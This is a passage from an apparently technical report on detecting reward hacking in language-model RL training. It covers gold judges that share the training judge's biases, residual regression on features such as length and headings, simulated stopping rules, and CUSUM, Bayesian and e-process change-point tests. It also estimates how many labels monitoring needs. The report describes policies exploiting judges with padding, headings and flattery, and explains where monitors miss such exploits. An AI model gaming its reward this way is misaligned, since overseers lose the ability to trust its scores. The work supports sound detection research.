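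Another diagnostic from Mahmoud and colleagues needs no judge. They showed the policy the rubric, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely those answers were without the rubric in the prompt. This difference shrinks if the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, the diagnostic reached its best value within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But under the strong judges it kept improving to the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The diagnostic can show when the policy stops learning the rubric, but not whether the rubric leaves something out.

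### A search agent scored by exact match

Scoring against exact answers avoids the problem of a biased gold judge. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a search agent on a reward that summed five terms. One measured word overlap with the correct answer, and another rewarded answers supported by the retrieved passages. The other three penalized extra searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. The agent could avoid these penalties whether or not its answer was right.

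| Step | Held-out exact match | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | about 26.8% | Reward rising |
| 1,000 | about 19.9% | Reward about 0.50, grounding about 88% |
| 1,302 | "bad" | Length and truncation increase sharply |
| 1,416 | "bad" | Collapse recurs after doubling the length limit |

Verma writes that reward and accuracy split at step 1,302, but his table shows that accuracy had already fallen by step 1,000. The split began between steps 500 and 1,000, so an alarm at step 1,302 would have come at least 300 steps late.

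The 6.9-point drop would be 2.6 standard errors with 500 questions at each checkpoint, but only 1.2 with 100 (own calculation). Exact match also marks a correct answer as wrong if it is worded differently, so a change in phrasing could contribute to the drop. Verma's solution was to multiply the behavioural terms by a factor that is zero when the answer does not overlap with the correct one.

### When the gold judge shares the bias

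The main objection to AI gold judges is that they may reward the same features as the training judge. Gao and colleagues raise this objection to their own experiment, noting that reward models may be substantially correlated. Yang and colleagues answer that a fixed bias shifts the whole gold curve up or down and can't make it fall while the proxy rises. That is correct for a constant bias, but a bias towards a feature affects the score more as the policy uses that feature more.

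Suppose true quality falls from 6.0 to 5.5 while the average number of headings rises from 2 to 7. If the gold judge adds 0.1 points per heading, its mean score is 6.2 at both checkpoints, which hides the drop in quality. The bias also adds 0.1 to the feature–gold slope, so a true slope of −0.05 appears as +0.05 and the monitor misses the decoupling (own calculations).

Shared bias therefore makes a flat or rising gold curve weak evidence that quality has held up. A falling curve is stronger evidence of a decline, because a shared bias toward the exploited feature would have pushed the curve up. It could still mislead if the gold judge penalizes the feature more than people do, as a judge told to value conciseness might penalize length. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a bias that changes with the policy's responses.

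Adding judges helps only if their errors differ. Three judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones (own calculation), and averaging does not remove a bias they all share. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, each panel judge agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. Compared with medical and science experts, the judges had a macro-F1 (the average of F1 for passes and for failures) of only about 80%. The two measures come from different responses and aren't directly comparable, and experts also disagree with one another, but high agreement within the panel is still poor evidence that the panel is right.

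The same comparison weakens the claim that the panel is more accurate than the strong training judge. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2% and 80.1% against the experts, within the panel judges' range of 79.4% to 81.3%, so the panel may be wrong when it rejects a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B credits. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at 76.3% and 74.5%. The experts graded answers from GPT-4 models, so these figures don't show how accurate the panel is on responses from a policy that has learned to exploit a judge.

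Each kind of check covers a different part of the problem:

| Check | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Panel using the same rubric | Criteria that the training judge wrongly credits | Errors shared by all judges, and flaws outside the rubric |
| Rubric-free comparison | Padding, false claims and irrelevance that the rubric doesn't penalize | Biases shared by all judges |
| Human spot checks | Errors shared by all AI judges | Rare exploits, and mistakes the raters don't notice |

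Human labels are most informative where the AI judges agree, since disagreements are already visible. People could check 100 criteria that the whole panel marked as met at an early checkpoint, and another 100 at a late one. If they reject 5 early and 15 late, the increase is 10 points with a standard error of about 4 (own calculation), which would suggest that the policy has also learned to satisfy the panel without meeting the criteria. People should also judge some whole answers without the rubric, to catch problems that it leaves out.

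### Tracing the gap to a feature

A gap between mean scores doesn't identify its cause. The search agent's reward was a sum of known terms, so an evaluator could log each term and see which one rose. An AI judge's score has no such breakdown, but regression can estimate one. For each response, subtract gold from proxy and fit the residual at each checkpoint:

proxy − gold = prompt intercept + b₁ × length + b₂ × headings + error.

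Both scores must be on a common scale. Two judges applying the same rubric already share one. For a reward model and human ratings, an evaluator can divide each score by its standard deviation at the first checkpoint and use the same divisors for the whole run. The prompt intercepts require at least two graded responses per prompt.

Each coefficient equals the proxy's slope on that feature minus the gold slope, with the other features held fixed. In this constructed example, six responses answer the same prompt:

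| Length (words) | Headings | Proxy | Gold | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 200 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 200 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 400 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 400 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 400 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Longer responses had larger residuals only because they tended to have more headings. Regressing the residual on length alone gives a coefficient of 0.33 points per 100 words. When the regression also includes the number of headings, the coefficient is zero for length and 0.5 points per heading (own calculations).

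The coefficients also show how much each feature contributes to a widening gap. Suppose the average number of headings rises from 1 to 5 between two checkpoints, the coefficient stays at 0.5, and the mean gap grows by 2.3 points. Headings then account for 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 points of that growth. The remaining 0.3 must come from something else, such as flattery in every response, which raises the intercepts. If the unexplained part grows, that is a reason to read responses for features nobody has measured.

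A positive coefficient doesn't necessarily mean decoupling. A coefficient of 0.5 could come from a proxy slope of 0.7 and a gold slope of 0.2. The judge would then over-reward headings, but headings would still correlate with better answers. In the table, the proxy slope is 0.5 and the gold slope is zero, so headings have decoupled. An evaluator should report both slopes alongside their difference.

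The effects of features that rise together are hard to separate. If length and headings correlate at 0.8 within prompts, the standard errors are 1.7 times as large as for uncorrelated features, and the same precision requires about 2.8 times as many labels (own calculation).

In a related analysis of their medical data, Mahmoud and colleagues subtracted each prompt's average over eight checkpoints, because hard prompts had both lower rubric scores and more errors, which hid the relation between the two. After this adjustment, the share of presence criteria met correlated at 0.53 with length and 0.20 with the number of incorrect claims, but −0.01 with the share of claims that were incorrect. Responses that met more of these criteria contained more errors mostly because they made more claims. The adjustment still pools checkpoints, so the training trend could account for part of these correlations.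 Fitting each checkpoint separately avoids this problem.

Residual regression can't detect a bias that both judges share. If both score responses 0.5 points too high per heading, the errors cancel and the coefficient on headings is zero. Repeating the regression with human scores as the reference would reveal the bias, though with wider error bars. To test whether headings cause the inflated scores or only occur alongside something else that does, an evaluator can add and remove headings with the double-rewriting method described earlier.

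## A simulated stopping rule and formal change-point tests

Gold scores from successive checkpoints are noisy, so a developer needs a rule for deciding when quality has started to fall. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a very simple rule that stops a run after two consecutive falls in its evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. Their results come from simulated runs and score curves, not real training. Each workload has 200 fine-tuning jobs, about 160 of them RLHF runs. In 60% of the RLHF runs, the score peaks between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declines, following the pattern Gao and colleagues found. In the other 40%, which count as healthy, the score keeps rising. The simulator adds random noise to the scores.

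| Stopping rule | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive falls in evaluation score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss stops improving | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop every RLHF run at 65% progress | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

The loss-plateau rule does badly because the simulated loss levels off at about the same point in both kinds of run. That is an assumption of the simulator, although a plausible one.

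The last column doesn't match Zhang and colleagues' description of it as the share of healthy RLHF runs that each rule stops, because the rule that stops every RLHF run scores 64.5% rather than 100%. The numbers would fit if the healthy group also included the roughly 40 jobs of other types, which that rule never stops. In that case, the two-fall rule's false-alarm rate among healthy RLHF runs alone would be about 2.3% (own calculation).

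### Threshold, noise and evaluation interval

About 92 jobs per workload were past their peak (own calculation). Stopping after a single fall in score ended 127 jobs, so at least 35 of those stops were mistakes. Requiring two falls ended 93 jobs. Requiring three ended 57, which missed more than a third of the declining jobs. Requiring four ended only two, because most jobs finished before their scores could fall that many times.

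Noise in the evaluation score makes the rule less accurate. After the peak, the simulated score drops by between 0.10 and 0.30.

| Standard deviation of noise | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.03 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.08 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.12 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

The headline results fall between the first two rows, so they apply to a fairly precise evaluation. An accuracy near 50% measured on 100 questions has a standard error of 0.05 (own calculation).

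Zhang and colleagues also varied how often they evaluated each run. Evaluating every 5% of the run saved 24.1% of the planned compute, compared with 9.9% for every 15% and 0.7% for every 30%. They conclude that frequent evaluation can save more compute than it uses. However, stopping every declining run exactly at its peak would save only about 20% (own calculation), and the rule can't stop a run until two evaluations after the peak. So at the 5% interval, it must have stopped some runs that were still improving. The paper doesn't report false alarms for this comparison.

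### Two falls in a flat run

The low false-alarm rate depends on scores continuing to rise in healthy runs, but many real runs level off. If the true score is flat and each evaluation has independent noise, every ordering of the scores is equally likely, so the chance of an alarm is the fraction of orderings that trigger one.

Three scores can come in six orders, and only highest–middle–lowest contains two consecutive falls, so the chance is 1/6. Four scores can come in 24 orders. The first three scores fall twice in 4 of these orders, and the last three also fall twice in 4. The order that falls all the way is in both groups, so 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 orders contain two consecutive falls, and the chance is 7/24, or 29%.

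Evaluating every 15% of a run gives six scores, at 15%, 30% and so on up to 90%. Of their 720 orders, 349 avoid two consecutive falls. The chance of a false alarm is therefore

1 − 349/720 ≈ 52%.

With seven evaluations, the chance for a flat run is 60%. It rises to 85% with 12 evaluations and 96% with 19, the number that the 5% interval gives (own calculations, as are the others in this passage). Zhang and colleagues may also have evaluated each run at its end. Otherwise a run that peaks at 70% would have only two evaluations after the peak, and the first of these might still be higher than the last one before the peak.

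Noise is less likely to trigger a false stop during steady improvement. If the true score rises between evaluations by one standard deviation of the noise, the chance of a false stop over six evaluations is at most 6%. Requiring three consecutive falls instead of two also helps, lowering the chance for a flat run from 52% to 11%.

Stopping a flat run may do little harm, because the rule keeps the best checkpoint and the developer saves compute, but the alarm isn't evidence that the policy was exploiting its reward. When only 20% of the simulated RLHF runs decline, the rule's precision is 89.1%, but it would be about 33% if the healthy runs were all flat instead of rising. The rule also doesn't use the proxy reward, so it can't distinguish overoptimization from a run in which both scores collapse.

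Zhang and colleagues considered formal change-point methods but chose to count falls because platform operators can easily interpret the threshold. They say the main missing test is replaying real training logs.

### A broken-line fit after the run

When a run has finished, an evaluator can look for a change using all the checkpoints at once. For the proxy–gold gap, the simplest model is a line that bends at an unknown checkpoint τ:

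gap(t) = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ) + error.

The gap changes by b per checkpoint before τ and by b + c afterwards. The evaluator fits the model at every possible τ and keeps the τ with the smallest sum of squared errors (SSE). *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) uses a more general version in which the regression coefficients before and after the break are unrelated, so the line can jump as well as bend.

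A likelihood-ratio test compares the bent line with a straight one. With normal errors and n checkpoints, the statistic is

LR = n × ln(SSE of straight line / SSE of bent line).

The usual chi-squared threshold of 3.84 is too low here, because testing many break points makes it more likely that noise alone will exceed it. A simple remedy is to simulate straight-line series with the same noise, find the best break in each, and set the threshold at the test statistic that only 5% of them exceed.

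The test has little power in a short run, and records from earlier healthy runs can help more than a better test. Suppose the gap is flat for the first six of 12 checkpoints and then widens by half a standard error per checkpoint. By the end it is three standard errors above its old level, but the bend adds only about 2.2 to the expected statistic, because a tilted straight line fits nearly as well. If the line is already known from healthy runs, the same change adds about 23 (own calculations, assuming the noise level is known).

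### CUSUM during the run

A monitor needs a test that it can update at each checkpoint. E. S. Page published one such test, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), in 1954 for industrial quality control. It adds up deviations that are individually small but keep going in the same direction.

To watch for a fall in the feature–gold slope, first convert each estimate to standard errors below its healthy baseline:

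y = (baseline slope − estimated slope) / standard error.

Then update a running total, starting from zero:

C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + y(t) − k).

The monitor raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. It subtracts the reference value k at every checkpoint so that small fluctuations don't accumulate. According to the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026), the best k is half the shift to be detected, and a common default is 0.5, for a shift of one standard deviation. To monitor the proxy–gold gap, an evaluator would reverse the sign of y so that a rise counts as positive.

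In this invented run, the baseline slope is 1.0 point per 100 words, each estimate has a standard error of 0.2, k is 0.5 and h is 5. The true slope drops after checkpoint 6.

| Checkpoint | Estimated slope | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
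| 9 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 | **6.0** |
| 11 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 9.5 |

At checkpoint 8, for example, C is 1.0 + 2.5 − 0.5 = 3.0. The alarm comes at checkpoint 10, the fourth after the change, although no single estimate is more than 2.5 standard errors below the baseline. C was last zero at checkpoint 6, which dates the change to checkpoint 7. The average y since then is 2.0, so the current slope is about 0.6.

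The two-fall rule would have stopped this run sooner, at checkpoint 8, but it gives a false alarm in 85% of flat 12-checkpoint series, compared with about 1% for this CUSUM (own calculations).

The alarm also doesn't mean that decoupling has occurred, because a slope of 0.6 is lower than before but still positive. An evaluator who cares only about a fall to zero is looking for a shift of five standard errors, so k should be 2.5. With that setting, C stays at zero throughout the example.

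### False alarms against detection delay

Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. The standard measure of this tradeoff is the average run length, the mean number of observations until an alarm. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, gives the figures below for a two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, and for a rule that raises an alarm only when a single value is more than three standard deviations from the baseline.

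| True shift (standard deviations) | CUSUM | Three-standard-deviation rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 38.0 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

A training run may have only 10 to 20 checkpoints, whereas a factory may inspect thousands of items. If the slope shifts by one standard error halfway through a 12-checkpoint run, the CUSUM alarm comes on average at about checkpoint 16, after training has ended. In a 20-checkpoint run, it comes at about checkpoint 20. The CUSUM is still much faster than the single-value rule, which would take 44 checkpoints to detect the shift.

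A limit designed for 465 checkpoints between false alarms is stricter than a short run needs. Lowering h to 3 and watching only for falls in the slope reduces the average delay from 10.4 checkpoints to about 6.4 for a one-standard-error shift. The mean time to a false alarm is then about 119 checkpoints, so almost 10% of healthy 12-checkpoint runs would trigger one (own calculations, from a standard approximation). Even with these changes, the test would usually miss a shift that begins in the second half of the run.

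Adding labels at each checkpoint helps more than lowering the limit, because it reduces the standard error. Quadrupling the labels halves the standard error, so a one-standard-error shift becomes a two-standard-error shift, and the average delay at the original limit falls from 10.4 checkpoints to 4.0. The next section shows how to calculate the number of labels needed.

Developers can also start C at h/2 instead of zero. The textbook chapter reports that this cuts the delay for a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 to 6.35, while the time to a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430. This helps when a change is present from the start, as with the legal model, whose accuracy was already falling by step 45.

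Average run lengths can mislead when training runs are short, because a few very long waits for an alarm raise the mean. *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024) documents an R package that also calculates run-length quantiles, which an evaluator can use to find the chance of an alarm within 12 checkpoints.

### Uncertain baselines, trends and correlated errors

All these figures are for a known baseline. If an evaluator estimates it from four early checkpoints, the estimate has a standard error half as large as that of a single checkpoint. An error of that size affects the CUSUM in the same way as a permanent shift of 0.5, which triggers an alarm after 38 checkpoints on average instead of 465. Labelling extra responses from the starting policy is worthwhile because it reduces this error.

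Healthy training also changes the series. The proxy–gold gap can widen even when gold is still improving, as in Gao and colleagues' example of a proxy with random noise. If it widens by a quarter of a standard error per checkpoint, the CUSUM crosses 5 at checkpoint 8 even without sampling noise (own calculation). The feature–gold slope has the same problem because it declines as a policy approaches the best length. An evaluator should subtract the trend seen in earlier healthy runs with the same training setup, or choose a k large enough to offset it.

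Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble each other, so a chance deviation at one often persists at the next. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when a model can stop reasoning, gives the classical guarantee that the mean time to a false alarm is at least γ if C adds up log likelihood ratios and the threshold h is ln γ. For the CUSUM above, this minimum is e⁵, or about 148 checkpoints. The guarantee assumes independent observations. If successive errors correlate at 0.5, the actual mean time could drop from several hundred checkpoints to a few dozen (own rough calculation).

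An evaluator can allow for this by using simulation to choose h. *Bagel* (2026), a fast Bayesian change-point method, draws its simulated noise from blocks of consecutive residuals, which preserves much of the correlation between them. The same approach would work with residuals from past training runs, if a developer has enough of them.

### Bayesian change-point detection

Bayesian online change-point detection calculates a probability for each possible time of the latest change, instead of comparing a total with a limit. With each new estimate, it raises the probability of the change times that make that estimate more likely and lowers the others. The prior probability of a change at each checkpoint, called the hazard, determines how much evidence the method needs to infer a change.

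This example uses the same invented run, with a hazard of 5% and a shift of two standard errors as the only possible change. The probability that the slope has dropped is 13% at checkpoint 7, 81% at checkpoint 8, 93% at checkpoint 9 and 99.6% at checkpoint 10. With a hazard of 1%, the probability at checkpoint 9 is only 69% (own calculations). The full method also estimates the size of the shift, which takes more data.

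One advantage over CUSUM is that the output includes a probability for each possible onset. But these probabilities depend on the hazard, and nobody has measured how often reward exploitation begins in a given developer's runs. Detection delays can also vary widely within one series. In *Bagel*'s test on the number of tokens generated by a commercial language-model service, the estimated changes were at positions 400, 675 and 981, and the alarms came at 407, 953 and 1,001, delays of 7, 278 and 20 (own calculation). The first and third changes were easier to detect because both the level and the daily pattern changed.

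### Tests that stay valid under repeated looks

An ordinary significance test is designed for one look at the data. Testing 12 independent checkpoints at the 5% level gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm (own calculation). An e-process avoids this problem by using a running measure of evidence that starts at 1, is never negative, and has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, whenever one decides to stop. *Deciding When to Switch* (2026), which applies e-processes to training image generators, gives the stopping rule, which is to reject the null hypothesis once the evidence reaches 1/α. The chance of a false rejection is then at most α, however many times one looks.

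For the slope monitor, one can multiply the evidence M at each checkpoint by exp(y − ½), the likelihood ratio for a one-standard-error drop. In the invented run, M falls to 0.03 by checkpoint 6, then rises to 12 at checkpoint 10 and 55 at checkpoint 11. With α = 5% the limit is 20, so the alarm comes at checkpoint 11, one checkpoint later than with CUSUM (own calculation).

The two methods differ only in the reset. CUSUM adds the same terms, y − ½, but never lets the total go below zero, so good early checkpoints don't offset the evidence of a later change. But it loses the lifetime guarantee, and any CUSUM will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) acknowledges that this reset separates its monitor from a true e-process, and that a baseline taken from average healthy behaviour may not hold at every step when the data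 are autocorrelated. It also cites the e-detector, a newer construction that allows restarts. E-detectors would suit a training monitor well, because the policy usually begins healthy.

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) comes closest to providing a ready-made test for comparing two checkpoints. The test classifies an update as improving accuracy, worsening it or leaving it unchanged within a set tolerance, and its error guarantee holds at any stopping time. An AI judge scores both versions on every prompt, and those scores determine which prompts people label. But the test is for mean accuracy, so a monitor would also need a version for the feature–gold slope.

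### Tests on real training runs

No published study appears to have applied CUSUM, Bayesian change-point detection or an e-process to the proxy–gold gap or a feature–gold slope in a real language-model run. Akter and colleagues' correlation alarm is related, but it doesn't accumulate evidence across checkpoints. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses CUSUM on real language-model checkpoints to find, in retrospect, when a model began to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The checkpoints come from pretraining, where there is no proxy reward to exploit. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) monitors rewards during training, but the agents aren't language models.

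Simpler alarms on real runs have performed much worse than the simulated rule. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested monitors on 100 failed and 200 healthy runs, with up to four checkpoints per run. They set each alarm threshold to allow about one false alarm per five healthy runs. Apart from a KL threshold, the best monitor was a classifier trained on statistics of the training curves, which caught 41% of the failures (95% interval 32% to 51%). A rule based on spikes in the loss caught 17%. The KL threshold caught 51%, but KL was also used to define 38 of the failures.

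These results aren't directly comparable with the 99.3% recall in the simulation, because the failures were runaway KL, collapsing rewards and jumps in the loss, and the monitors had no gold score. They still cast doubt on whether ordinary training logs provide reliable early warning. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the guide that includes the search-agent experiment, Verma writes that most failed runs show signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward breaks, such as falling entropy (less varied output) or a shrinking spread of rewards. But looking back at failed runs doesn't show how often the same signs appear in healthy ones. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that entropy also dipped in several successful runs, in one case just before a large improvement.

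That study's alarm therefore requires several signals together. With thresholds set on four collapsed GRPO runs, it caught all three collapses among 14 other runs and raised at most one false alarm in the remaining 11. Three out of three is encouraging but compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29% (own calculation). Such results can deteriorate quickly on new runs. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) tested an alarm for agents that learn a model of their environment, with a threshold chosen on 19 runs. On 12 later runs, the alarm had two correct detections, one false alarm and six misses.

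Testing a detector's delay also requires knowing when exploitation began, and real runs aren't labeled with that step. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* defines onset as the first step at which both the smoothed reward gap and the share of high-scoring responses with a known shortcut exceed set limits. It tries 12 pairs of limits and uses the most common onset. Smoothing can shift the onset by several steps, so a measured delay of one or two checkpoints would be unreliable.

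*SimHack* (2026) describes a more promising set of runs for such tests. The set contains 325 reinforcement-learning runs on coding problems under 33 training recipes, with rewards and detected exploits recorded at every step, and the researchers plan to release the data. An evaluator could choose k and h on some recipes and measure false alarms and delays on the others. Comparing CUSUM with the two-fall rule on the same runs would show how much CUSUM's added complexity helps.

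## How many gold labels a monitored run needs

A hypothetical run of 600 steps saves a checkpoint every 50 steps, 12 in all. The evaluator wants to know whether length, headings or self-praise has stopped correlating with quality. A program can measure all three features in every response, so one set of gold labels is enough for all three. The cost depends mainly on how many responses people must rate at each checkpoint. The sample sizes and costs below are this report's own calculations unless a source is named.

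### Labels per checkpoint

On Fisher's scale z, introduced earlier, the difference between two checkpoints with n labels each has a standard error of √(2/(n − 3)). A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a real difference 80% of the time if that difference is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n = 3 + 2 × 2.80² / (z₁ − z₂)².

| Fall in correlation | Difference on Fisher's scale | Labels per checkpoint | Labels for 12 checkpoints |
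|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 to 0.61 | 0.512 | 63 | 756 |
| 0.30 to 0 | 0.310 | 167 | 2,004 |
| 0.30 to 0.10 | 0.209 | 362 | 4,344 |
| 0.30 to 0.10, gold reliability 0.5 | 0.145 | 754 | 9,048 |

Akter and colleagues reported the drop from 0.84 to 0.61 in the correlation between an AI judge and human raters. Detecting it takes few gold labels because both correlations are high, and Fisher's scale stretches differences between high correlations. A single feature such as length rarely predicts quality that well. The correlations estimated earlier from the WebGPT, Stack and RLCD preferences were between 0.18 and 0.40, so the rows starting at 0.30 are more realistic for a feature monitor.

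The last row allows for noisy raters. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences in quality. A reliability of 0.5 multiplies every correlation by √0.5, so a fall from 0.30 to 0.10 appears as a fall from 0.21 to 0.07. Detecting this smaller fall takes roughly twice as many labels.

Having several people rate each response makes the average rating more reliable, but it's usually a poor use of their time. If one rating has a reliability of 0.5, the average of two has 0.67 and the average of three has 0.75. The number of responses needed per checkpoint falls from 754 to 558 and then to 493, but the number of ratings rises from 754 to 1,116 and then to 1,479. It's better to collect one rating each on more responses, and have a second person rate a small subset to measure the reliability.

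Comparing responses within prompts multiplies the number of labels needed by about k/(k − 1), where k is the number of responses per prompt. The 362 labels become 722 with two responses per prompt, 484 with four and 416 with eight.

These numbers are for 80% power, so the test misses one in five real falls at any given checkpoint. If decoupling persists, tests at later checkpoints may detect it, and a CUSUM can add up the evidence across checkpoints.

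### Matched pairs and mean scores

For feature-matched pairs, people choose the better of two responses of similar length, one from an early checkpoint and one from a late one. If quality at a given length hasn't changed, each wins half the time. The number of pairs needed to distinguish a win rate p from 50% is

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)².

This comes to 194 pairs for a win rate of 60% and 783 for 55%. Halving the margin quadruples the number of labels.

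*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a similar rule for 90% power, n ≈ 2.63/δ², where δ is the distance from 50%. A five-point margin then requires about 1,050 judgments. Lee counts only decisive judgments, not ties, so raters must judge more pairs than this. If they call 20% of pairs a tie, getting 194 decisive judgments means judging about 243 pairs. Ties are also more common when the margin is small, as it is likely to be between neighbouring checkpoints.

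Lee recommends estimating δ with a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. In a worked example, 50 judgments give a win rate of 56%, which implies a full study of about 731 judgments. But the 95% interval for that win rate is roughly 42% to 70%, so the full study could need as few as 66 judgments, or the two models could be equally good. For small margins, it makes more sense to decide in advance how large a loss of quality would matter and plan the study to detect it.

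If an answer key supplies the gold score, detecting a fall in mean accuracy from 50% to 45% takes about 1,560 independent questions per checkpoint. *evalci* does this calculation for any gap and can also simulate how the requirement changes when both models tend to fail the same questions. Answer keys make labels almost free, so the supply of held-out questions limits the sample size.

### The price of many looks

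Comparing each later checkpoint in the hypothetical run with the first gives 11 comparisons for each of three features, or 33 tests. If the tests were independent and each used a 5% significance level, a healthy run would have an 82% chance of at least one false alarm. With 20 later checkpoints and five features, there would be 100 tests, and a false alarm would be almost certain.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 100 tests, each must reach a level of 0.05%, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.48 standard errors. Since the number of labels depends on the square of the threshold plus 0.84, the correction multiplies it by

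(3.48 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 2.4.

For 33 tests the factor is about 2.1. Tripling the number of tests requires only 16% more labels, so adding one more plausible feature requires few extra labels.

*evalci* offers two alternatives to Bonferroni. Holm's method tests the p-values from smallest to largest, loosening the threshold after each one. It is never worse than Bonferroni, but it doesn't make the first alarm easier to trigger, because the smallest p-value must still meet the full Bonferroni threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, which suits reviewing many finished runs better than deciding whether to stop a run in progress.

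Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when tests are correlated, as they are here. All 11 comparisons share a baseline, and length and headings tend to rise together. The Romano–Wolf method resamples the data to estimate these correlations and sets the threshold accordingly. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends it for evaluations with at least 30 items, based on simulations.

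The evaluator could also use a sequential test for each feature, which already accounts for repeated checkpoints. The correction then only has to cover three features, and the factor falls to about 1.3. This factor doesn't include the power that a sequential test itself loses at any single checkpoint.

### A larger baseline and reused prompts

Every later checkpoint is compared with the first, so adding labels at the first checkpoint makes every comparison more precise. With 11 comparisons, the most efficient split gives the first checkpoint about √11 = 3.3 times as many labels as each later one. Detecting a fall from 0.30 to 0.10, without a correction for multiple tests, then takes 778 labels at the first checkpoint and 237 at each of the others. The total is 3,385, which is 22% less than the 4,344 needed with equal numbers at every checkpoint.

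Using the same prompts at every checkpoint saves labels for comparisons of mean gold scores. If c is the correlation between scores on the same prompts at two checkpoints, and the scores vary equally at both, then

variance with the same prompts = (1 − c) × variance with different prompts.

A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of labels. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports a saving of only a third for this case, but its formula gives a half. The benefit is smaller for the feature–gold slope, because comparing responses within prompts already removes differences in prompt difficulty. Reusing prompts then helps only if the slope varies from prompt to prompt, for example because headings improve essays but not short factual answers.

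The best number of responses per prompt depends on the quantity being measured. We need several responses per prompt to estimate a slope, but many prompts to estimate a mean. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, where question difficulty varies evenly between impossible and trivial, collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the mean by a third. That is worthwhile when a program grades the answers. If people grade them, the same number of labels would cover twice as many questions with one answer each, which cuts the variance by half.

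Multiple responses to the same prompt also require larger error bars. If the scores for a prompt's k responses correlate at c, then n labels are worth only

n / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent ones when estimating a mean. With four responses per prompt and c = 0.5, 400 labels are worth 160. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* measured the effect on three benchmarks. Allowing for related questions multiplied the standard error by 1.10 on RACE-H, 1.88 on MGSM and 3.05 on DROP, where many questions concern the same passage.

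*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. A plan based on such errors would need 2.8 to 6.3 times as many labels as it specifies. The paper's remedy is to resample whole questions, not individual responses, when calculating an interval. A checkpoint monitor should therefore resample each prompt together with all its responses from every checkpoint.

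### Sampling the extremes of a feature

Two answers of 290 and 310 words provide little information about the value of extra length. To detect a change of Δ in the slope between two checkpoints, the number of labels at each is about

n = 2 × 2.80² × σ² / (s_x² × Δ²),

where s_x is the standard deviation of the feature and σ is the standard deviation of the gold score that the feature does not explain. Doubling the spread of the feature therefore cuts the number of labels fourfold.

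In the earlier range-restriction example, σ was 1.73 points and the slope was +1 point per 100 words. Detecting a fall in the slope to zero takes about 47 labels per checkpoint if response lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words, and 294 once the standard deviation has narrowed to 40. An evaluator can reduce that to 74 by choosing responses to label whose lengths have a standard deviation of 80 words.

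If response lengths are normally distributed, labelling only the longest 6% and the shortest 6% doubles the spread of lengths in the labelled sample. The evaluator must generate about eight responses for each one labelled, but counting words takes almost no compute. The evaluator can also do this within prompts. If the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt and people rate only the longest and the shortest, each label provides about 4.3 times as much information about the slope as a label from a random group of four.

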